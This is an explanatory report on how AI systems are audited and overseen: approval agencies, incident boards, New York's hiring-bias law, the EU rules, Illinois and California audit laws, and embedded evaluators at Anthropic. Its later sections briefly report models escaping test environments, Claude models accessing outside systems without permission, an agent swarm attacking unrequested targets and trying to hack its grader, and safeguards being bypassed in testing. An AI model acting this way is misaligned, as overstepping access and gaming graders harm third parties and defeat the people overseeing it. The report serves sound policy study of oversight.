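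Tutt models the approval agency on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It would sort algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain, leave most of them alone, and require approval before sale for the most opaque and dangerous. Developers would have to meet statistical standards. In one of Tutt's examples, a developer must show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car will be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles.

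Meeting that standard would require a great deal of test driving. By the 3/n rule for clean test results, a developer would need about 265 million miles (3 / 1.13 × 100 million) without a fatal accident. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12 years. The agency would therefore have to accept weaker evidence, such as simulations or rates of minor crashes, or approve the car for limited uses first. Tutt suggests, for example, approving an algorithm for cruise control on motorways only.

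Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, favours adding a body that examines failures after they happen. His model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how the board's investigators can visit the crash site, see flight and maintenance records, and interview staff. They can't make rules, so the Federal Aviation Administration decides what airlines and manufacturers must change. Shneiderman told GeekWire that a similar body for algorithms would need "a flight data recorder for every algorithm", meaning a record that investigators could follow afterwards. An essay summarised in Maryland Today cited the 737 MAX crashes in arguing for such a board.

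Separating the investigator from the regulator keeps regulators from judging their own decisions. If the FAA alone investigated the MAX, for example, it would be judging its decision to certify the aircraft. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The drawback is that a company or regulator can ignore good advice. Shneiderman's lecture slides, *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017), list the power to enforce recommendations among the things a new board's designers must consider. The 2025 paper on incidents goes further and proposes a government agency that can both investigate AI incidents and order security changes. That would be faster, but the agency might later have to investigate a failure that its own orders had caused.

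*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments require AI developers to buy regulation from licensed private regulators, which could collect fines and impose requirements. The government would set the outcomes and supervise the market, leaving much of the detailed work to these companies. The idea is that private regulators can pay higher salaries and change their methods faster than a government department.

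Since developers can choose and switch regulators, they might simply pick the most lenient. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) argues that private regulators should compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they achieve public goals, because the government holds them all to the same outcomes. This could work for frequent, countable harms such as car crashes, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 2% chance. After five years, the careful regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record, and the lax one still has a 90% chance. The government would probably see no difference between them except that the lax one is cheaper.

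Several US states have passed laws on a more modest version of this idea, independent verification organisations. These are private bodies that a public authority recognises as qualified to assess AI developers or systems. Kalkar and colleagues propose that these organisations check systems against requirements that others have set, without deciding which risks deserve regulation. Under their proposal, whether a system needs a check would also depend on how people use it. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside assessment.

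Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing a fixed set of audit methods does harm, because the field ends up with many inconsistent standards that soon go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to handle images. In early 2023, programmers combined several copies of a language model into AutoGPT, which could pursue plans with many steps. Developers' earlier audits had not tested for anything like it. Manheim and colleagues therefore want a permanent board that keeps revising the standards. They also want audits to cover how a developer trains its models and how it treats safety internally, which inspections in nuclear power already cover.

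Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The AI version would be a non-profit so that it could pay higher salaries than a government does, but a government would give final approval to its standards. It would accredit auditors, fine them, and withdraw accreditation after serious violations. To check an audit, it could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access.

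The accounting board is a useful precedent partly because of its limits. Companies still pay their auditors, and Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favor of it. The board's own staff have also leaked its inspection plans. In 2015, the accounting firm KPMG hired a board official, who brought a confidential list of audits that the board planned to inspect. Other employees leaked later lists, one of them while hoping for a job at KPMG. If an oversight body's staff can double their pay by joining the firms they inspect, it needs strict rules about when they may leave and what they may take.

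### When a government should do its own testing

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at who does the auditing in nine existing regimes, which range from aircraft and medical software to company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves in four circumstances, which the study groups under the name "criticality":

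- The risks are uncertain.
- A failure could badly hurt people outside the company.
- It is expensive to verify what the company says.
- The auditor has to see sensitive information.

Public bodies also did more of the auditing themselves in industries that a few companies dominate. An agency can examine six developers itself, but it would struggle to examine every maker of radio equipment. In less dangerous industries with many companies, private auditors do most of the audits and officials check the auditors.

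The study scored each regime from 1 to 3 on these and similar factors. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while company accounts and radio devices scored 1.43. Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on assumptions about its dangers. That range covers most of the gap between radio devices and nuclear cybersecurity, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can't use the scores to settle who should audit it.

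For those who think the risks are high, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, or experts those bodies appoint, run the tests that involve national security or need access to a model's internals. Private firms could check a developer's management and security, and run standard black-box tests, under public supervision. The public bodies would need access to models, facilities and the private auditors' evidence, and some of their staff would need security clearances. Industry fees could cover part of the cost.

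Stein and colleagues estimate that an oversight body would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. Most should have technical skills, as in the FDA's audit teams, where more than 70% are specialists. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that its American counterpart had far less.

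The estimate of hundreds is rough. Stein and colleagues scaled the number of public auditors in each industry to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion. Nuclear cybersecurity's roughly 40 auditors became 1,250 to 2,000, while the 1,200 for medical devices became 100 to 200. By this method, an AI industry with ten times the revenue would need ten times the auditors, even if it released no more models.

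The study also describes how regulatory regimes operate but doesn't measure whether they are effective. Aviation is one of its clearest examples of heavy public involvement, yet regulators still certified the flawed 737 MAX.

### When the staff know less than the system

None of those nine regimes has to assess a product whose judgement is better than its inspectors' own. An approval agency has an important advantage in assessing such a product, because it can refuse permission when it can't tell whether the product is safe.

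Tutt describes how an American company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale abroad. The FDA held up the application for a year, apparently because the company's claims did not match even basic animal tests, and in that time it emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. The FDA's staff had not predicted this, and scientists did not identify the protein involved until 2010. The staff only had to recognise that the evidence was poor, which is much easier than knowing what the drug would do.

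This success depended on people in other countries who were already taking the drug, and thousands of their children were born with disabilities. If every country had waited, the delay alone would have revealed nothing. An AI agency that refuses a release must therefore say what evidence would change its mind. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A strict AI agency might give companies a similar reason to research how models work. But that research may fail, and the agency would then have to choose between blocking every advanced model and lowering its standard.

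An accident investigation body can also do useful work when its staff are less able than the system they are investigating. They know that something went wrong, have records of what happened, and can spend months on a single case. But this helps only with failures that people notice and survive. Unlike a plane crash, a bad ten-year economic plan might leave a country slightly poorer than it would have been, with no obvious failure to investigate.

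The other designs mostly assume that someone has the expertise to audit these systems. A standards board has to know what a good audit of a superhuman system looks like. Licensed private regulators can hire better people than a government can, but the government still has to judge whether they are succeeding. A supervisor that repeats an audit can catch careless or dishonest auditors, as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat. But if the system exceeds the abilities of both the supervisor and the auditor, they may agree and both be wrong. Public testers are the most affected by a lack of expertise, because they are useful only if they can find faults themselves.

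Any of these bodies could adopt the approval agency's rule that missing evidence counts against the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for access, under which the auditor should assume the worst if a company withholds something without a good reason. A legislature could extend the rule to cases where the auditor has seen everything and still can't judge the system. Developers would object, with some justification, that this punishes them for the auditors' limitations. Without the rule, though, the risk falls on the public, who are even less able to judge the system.

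### The case against new bodies

Withholding approval can also cause harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an opinion article, describes how the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after Europe did, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays in approving beta blockers, the class of drugs that includes propranolol, caused thousands of deaths a year. People blame officials when a drug they approved kills someone, but rarely when patients die waiting for one. An AI agency would have the same incentive to be too cautious, and because a general-purpose model has so many uses, delaying it could slow down medicine, science and much else.

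The article less convincingly compares the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models stay in use. The drug figure starts at discovery, so it includes years of laboratory work and trials as well as the agency's review. Still, even a six-month review would take up much of a model's useful life. The article also argues that large companies can absorb legal costs and delays that would ruin a start-up, and that requiring approval for a system that produces speech may violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. A high threshold would exempt most start-ups, but courts could strike down even a well-designed American approval agency on free-speech grounds.

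A new body may also end up serving the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says this is most likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. A body whose staff can't understand the systems has to ask the developers to explain them, and over time it may come to see the risks as the developers do. Tutt accepts this danger but thinks scattered, weak regulation is worse. Brundage and colleagues would reserve a significant share of the seats on their proposed supervisor's board for people from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

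Private auditors have another reason to avoid the most dangerous systems. They are much smaller than the companies they audit, so a lawsuit over one bad audit, or over an honest report that lowers a developer's share price, could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. This protection would have to be narrow, or victims might be unable to hold either the developer or the auditor liable.

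The most serious objection to an oversight body is that a weak one can be worse than none. In *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, the AI Now Institute warns of "check-box certification" that distracts from the enforcement powers governments already have. Before the trial in Gujarat, the regulator had certified auditors, rules on rotation and many audit reports, but it treated reviewing the reports as a formality. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable, so those involved knew not to rely on them. A hospital that buys a certified AI system would lack such inside knowledge and might skip checks it would otherwise have done.

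## Laws and public bodies that audit AI systems

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing *Local Law 144 of 2021*, the first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers tools that score or select candidates for jobs and promotions. Other governments have since adopted different ways of checking AI systems, some of which have not started yet.

| Regime | Who examines the system | Access | What the public sees | What happens on failure |
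|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (since 2023) | An outside auditor | Not defined | A summary of the audit | Fines of up to $500, then up to $1,500, for breaking the law's rules; no pass mark |
| EU, Digital Services Act (since 2023) | An outside auditor the platform hires; vetted researchers | Auditors: relevant data, premises and answers from staff. Researchers: data they apply for | The audit report without confidential parts, and the platform's response | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
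| EU, AI Act, general-purpose models (powers since August 2026) | The EU's AI Office, or experts it appoints | Documents, the model and source code | The developer's summary of its training data | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; recall of the model |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | An outside auditor the developer hires | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | A summary and a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
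| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (2028 and 2029) | Private auditors that the state designates or registers | No new rights | The state's criteria and a register of auditors | The auditor can lose its status |
| Virginia, HB 797 (2026) | Nobody yet | None | Nothing yet, since the law only orders a study | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute (since 2023) | Government staff | Whatever the developer agrees to | Selected findings | No power to stop a release |
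| US pre-release framework (June 2026) | Federal officials | The model, up to 30 days before release | Very little | No penalty in the framework, but officials have other powers |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | Left to the companies | Reports go to the company's board | No legal penalty |

None of these regimes requires anyone to publish an algorithm's code or weights.

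### New York's hiring law

An employer in New York may use a hiring tool covered by the law only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that screens 100 men and 100 women, and advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the "impact ratio" for women is 40/50, or 0.8. American officials generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal impact, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it would risk a lawsuit under older discrimination laws.

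*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also don't specify how the auditor should access the algorithm or what evidence to collect. An auditor may leave out data from particular periods, as long as the report discloses the omission.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. Only 18 had posted audit reports, and 13 had posted the notice for candidates. But the investigators could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a tool counts only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a reason to override other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. If a company's recruiters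 look briefly at each application after software has ranked it, the company might sincerely conclude that the law doesn't apply.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours, and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. The researchers knew of no central collection of audits. Some employers erased earlier results by posting new audits at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had properly saved it.

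In the published audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, but an employer with worse results had a good reason to decide that the law did not cover its tool. The ratios also leave out candidates who didn't state their sex or race, and Gerchick and colleagues found that counting these candidates could often bring a tool's ratio below 0.8.

Suppose 400 men, 400 women and 200 people who don't state their sex apply for jobs. The tool advances 200 of the men (50%) and 180 of the women (45%), so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Suppose also that the 200 who didn't state their sex are half men and half women, and the tool advances 60 of those men and 20 of those women. The true selection rates are 260 out of 500 men (52%) and 200 out of 500 women (40%), and the ratio is 0.77.

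For tools that produce scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer who interviews only the top 5% of applicants can learn very little from this comparison about who gets an interview.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) by DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a vendor's website, reports that city officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. It also reports that the city had received two complaints in two years, and that only 3 of the 12 test calls the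 Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line reached the right place.

The city agreed to carry out more checks of its own, which is probably the most important change. Complaints were unlikely to reveal much, because rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved, especially when an employer breaks the law by not posting a notice.

### Audits and researchers under the Digital Services Act

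The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem with coverage because the European Commission names the companies that must be audited. These companies run online platforms or search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its recommendation system creates.

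To keep auditors independent, the Act bars them from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules address part of what went wrong at Enron, but the platform still chooses and pays the auditor.

If the audit finds failings, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain what it will do instead. It later publishes the audit report and its response. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission gets the full text. Platforms also have to describe the main criteria their recommendation systems use, but they don't have to release the code.

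Platforms published the first of these audit reports in late 2024. The most prominent finding under the Act so far came from the Commission's own investigation. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping an inadequate public record of its adverts, and obstructing researchers' access to public data. It had reached these conclusions provisionally in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out.

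X was therefore voluntarily publishing much of its ranking code while failing to provide the legally required data that researchers need to study how posts spread. In October 2025 the Commission also provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

Since late October 2025 researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator for platform data that isn't public. The regulator checks that they have no commercial interest, can protect the data, and need it to study a risk to society. If they qualify, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data. This is close to Pasquale's "qualified transparency", except that the researchers choose their own questions and must publish their results. Their research may be better than a yearly audit at finding problems that aren't on any compliance checklist.

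### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, or it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for the source code and for access to the model through an online interface or other technical means.

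By default, the Act's strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois, so the Act can cover frontier models that those states' laws do not. The Commission can fine a developer and restrict or recall its model. The Act is the only regime in the table that gives a public body both a legal right to examine a frontier model and an express power to take it off the market.

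The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models for only four months, since 2 August 2026. How well it uses them will depend largely on whether it can hire the hundreds of auditors that Stein and colleagues thought such a body would need. The public may also find it hard to judge the office's work, because the Act doesn't require it to publish its evaluations and officials must protect trade secrets.

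### The audit that Illinois requires

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large AI developers to be open about their safety practices, but Illinois was the first state to also require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act's audit rule applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

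From January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, protects the weights, and handles risks from models it uses internally. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to delay any model that gives beginners "substantial help" in making a biological weapon. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests it described, who approved the release, and whether anyone overruled a bad result. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether "substantial help" is the right limit, or whether the tests could detect such help in a model that was hiding its ability.

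An auditor can do most of this work even if the model is far more capable than the auditor, because the work is mainly checking what people in the company did. That makes the law more practical than one that requires a verdict on the model's safety. But a developer with a weak framework can pass by following it, much as in the assessments that the German Marshall Fund criticised for comparing a firm with its own goals. The compute threshold leaves another gap, because the framework has to cover only models above the threshold, even if the developer has also trained very capable models below it.

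The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act doesn't mention access to model weights or a right to run tests. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict copying or even note-taking, which could make it hard to compare hundreds of pages of records.

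Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact on much the same terms as under California's SB 53. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency also receive a redacted report. Another clause exempts unredacted reports they hold from public records requests, which implies that the legislature expected officials to obtain some. However, the Act gives them no clear right to demand one.

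The developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different firm the following year. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, the fee can't depend on the findings, and the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. But the Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, how many years the relationship can last, or how soon the auditor's staff can join the developer. An auditor under this law could face many of the same pressures as Andersen.

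The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second level of assurance costs $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping a first audit could be less than the price of the audit. Most developers will probably comply anyway to avoid bad publicity. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and the Act doesn't let the state stop a release because of a bad audit.

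### Whether there is anyone to do the audit

Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law "describes a profession that does not exist." The column appeared in the Chicago Tribune and later in a trade publication for accountants, some of whom might want to do the audits. The Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing. AI auditors do not yet have such standards, which accountants have had decades to agree on.

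Businesses, which would bear much of the cost of audits, have made a similar complaint about California's plan to register auditors. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the plan "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's work. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws and advised legislators on these, testified in favour of the plan and compared it to the audited financial statements that businesses depend on.

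The shortage of trained auditors is probably easier to solve than the lack of reliable tests. Developers in Illinois will need auditors in 2028, which gives firms a reason to hire and train people now. Accounting firms that can check internal controls could work with specialists who can test models. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that designing evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure is still notoriously difficult. Since Illinois audits will mainly check compliance, the first ones may avoid the hardest measurement problems, but they will tell the public less about the models.

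### California's rules for auditors, and Virginia's study

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creates a register of auditors, according to Fox-Sowell (2026) in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*.

The first law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising these organisations. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an organisation at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending organisations that mislead it or do poor work. Its working groups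 must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which should bring in expertise but also gives the industry some influence over who checks it.

The law doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations. A developer might still want to, because if someone sues over harm from a model, the court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, though the audit won't settle the case.

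According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a new state commission write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The final law gives the work to an existing agency and drops the two sets.

The second law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with the state's AI laws must be registered. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Some accountants and accounting firms are exempt from parts of the law because another state board already regulates them.

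The rules on auditors changing jobs became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes for a job there can wait until the report is finished. The law also has a general rule against relationships that would impair auditors' independence, but that is harder to enforce than a fixed period.

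Illinois will therefore require developers to hire auditors without certifying who is qualified, and California's rules for auditors won't require developers to hire them. The dates are also poorly matched, because the Illinois audits begin on California's deadline for publishing its criteria, a year before the deadline for opening its register.

Virginia has only ordered a study of whether the state should have a framework for independent verification organisations. HB 797, printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), assigned the study to a legislative commission, with a report due by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do and, if it recommended a framework, whether to license the organisations. A budget amendment, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*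 (2026), provided an extra $25,000 for the work, less than a tenth of the cost of the cheapest audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

The idea has broad political support. Virginia's two chambers passed the law by 84 votes to 14 and 40 to 0, according to Fathom (2026), which promotes this kind of auditor and sponsored California's SB 813. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

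### Governments that test models themselves

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with its own staff, often before release. No law entitles it to see them, so it depends on agreements with developers. It publishes some results and shares others privately, and developers have fixed weaknesses it reported. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although this took its experts much longer on some newer systems.

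When access is voluntary, a developer may show more to a tester who can't fine it, and the two sides can agree on a test in days instead of arguing about legal powers. But the institute needs the same companies to cooperate on their next models, which may make it reluctant to publish harsh findings. It also can't delay a release if it needs more time for testing.

The United States adopted a more forceful version of this arrangement in June 2026. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the executive order behind it was titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", and OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules the next day. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump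 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An article in Lawfare argues that the result is, in practice, a licensing system.

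Whether the executive order amounts to licensing depends on what a licence is. A licensing law makes it illegal to release a product without permission, which the order does not do. But a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will probably think carefully before refusing a request. If officials can use other powers to block a release, the company may in effect need their approval.

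A formal licensing system would also give developers some protections. The approval agencies described earlier publish their criteria, work to deadlines and give reasons for refusals, which companies can challenge in court. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that the government would not disclose information about its framework. Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials run good tests, treat competitors equally or act on what they find. Secrecy is reasonable for a dangerous test result but much harder to justify for the framework's rules.

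### The White House Accord

Six technology companies made a broader promise on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.) The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and release frontier models:

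1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including any risk that it will help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, or break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

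The companies had good reason to promise something, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. In four cases, Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

The accord has no legal force, though it leaves open the possibility of putting the measures into law later. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, one of the president's AI advisers, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

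Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining an independent auditor. The accord doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One of Desai's examples is an auditor judging controls it helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if companies had to use accredited assessors, but the criticism is still sound.

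Enron had versions of all four layers: internal controls, an internal audit function, an outside auditor and an audit committee on its board. But it had outsourced much of its internal auditing to Andersen, which was also its outside auditor. The accord calls for an independent auditor but does not rule out such an arrangement. From 2028, any signatory that meets the Illinois thresholds will need an auditor that has no financial interest in the company and has people who understand the safety of frontier models. Until then, each company can decide who counts as independent.

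## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Anthropic had started choosing its outside evaluators before it signed the White House Accord. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer let a team of outsiders work inside the company, see roughly what employees see, and publish its conclusions. Developers would not have to publish their weights, data or plans. METR's work at Anthropic in the following weeks is the closest thing so far to a trial of this kind of embedded evaluation.

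### A proposal borrowed from banking

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down AI development. The first is that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of more AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

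In the plan's first step, each frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and finally their governments seek agreements with authoritarian governments. A company that promises to slow down wants to know that its rivals are slowing down too, so someone has to be able to check. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

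Amodei compares having outside evaluators work inside AI companies to bank supervision. In the United States, government examiners work all year on the largest banks, often from the banks' own offices. They read loan files and internal reports and question the staff.

Bank examiners are a good comparison for METR on access but a weaker one on almost everything else. They work for the government, the law entitles them to a bank's records, and their agencies can fine the bank or order it to change. METR has none of these powers, but it can publish its findings, while the law keeps secret most of what bank examiners find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its supervisors had been slow to make it act on them, and its customers had no way of knowing about them.

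### What Anthropic agreed to

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

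The fullest account of the terms of METR's work inside Anthropic is in a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto these assessments.

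Anthropic has a contractual right to redact information from an evaluator's published report. The right covers narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Krywko reports that Amodei had also said in September that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

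These terms give METR much more freedom than it had before. When METR evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could edit the text that METR (2026) published on 1 September.

| | Claude Mythos 5.1 evaluation (September) | Assessment of AI's effect on research (November) | Terms announced on 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR sees | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of online access to the model | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see |
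| What Anthropic may change | It could edit the draft, and METR approved the result | It could remove anything not already public | It can remove information in narrow categories |
| What METR may say about the changes | That Anthropic had the chance to edit | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether important findings depended on it | Also whether it thinks the redactions justified |

The November assessment came out after the October announcement, but METR had begun it in August, and Anthropic still had the broader right to redact. So no major report has yet come out in which Anthropic could redact only material in the narrow categories.

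EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also works with the evaluator SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic's largest partner is the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead work on testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year each. By comparison, METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, according to its *Updates* page.

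Accenture can supply many more evaluators than METR, but it is less clearly independent. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on it. An evaluator whose firm earns money by installing a product has a reason to avoid alarming its customers. Andersen's consulting work for Enron created a similar conflict. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

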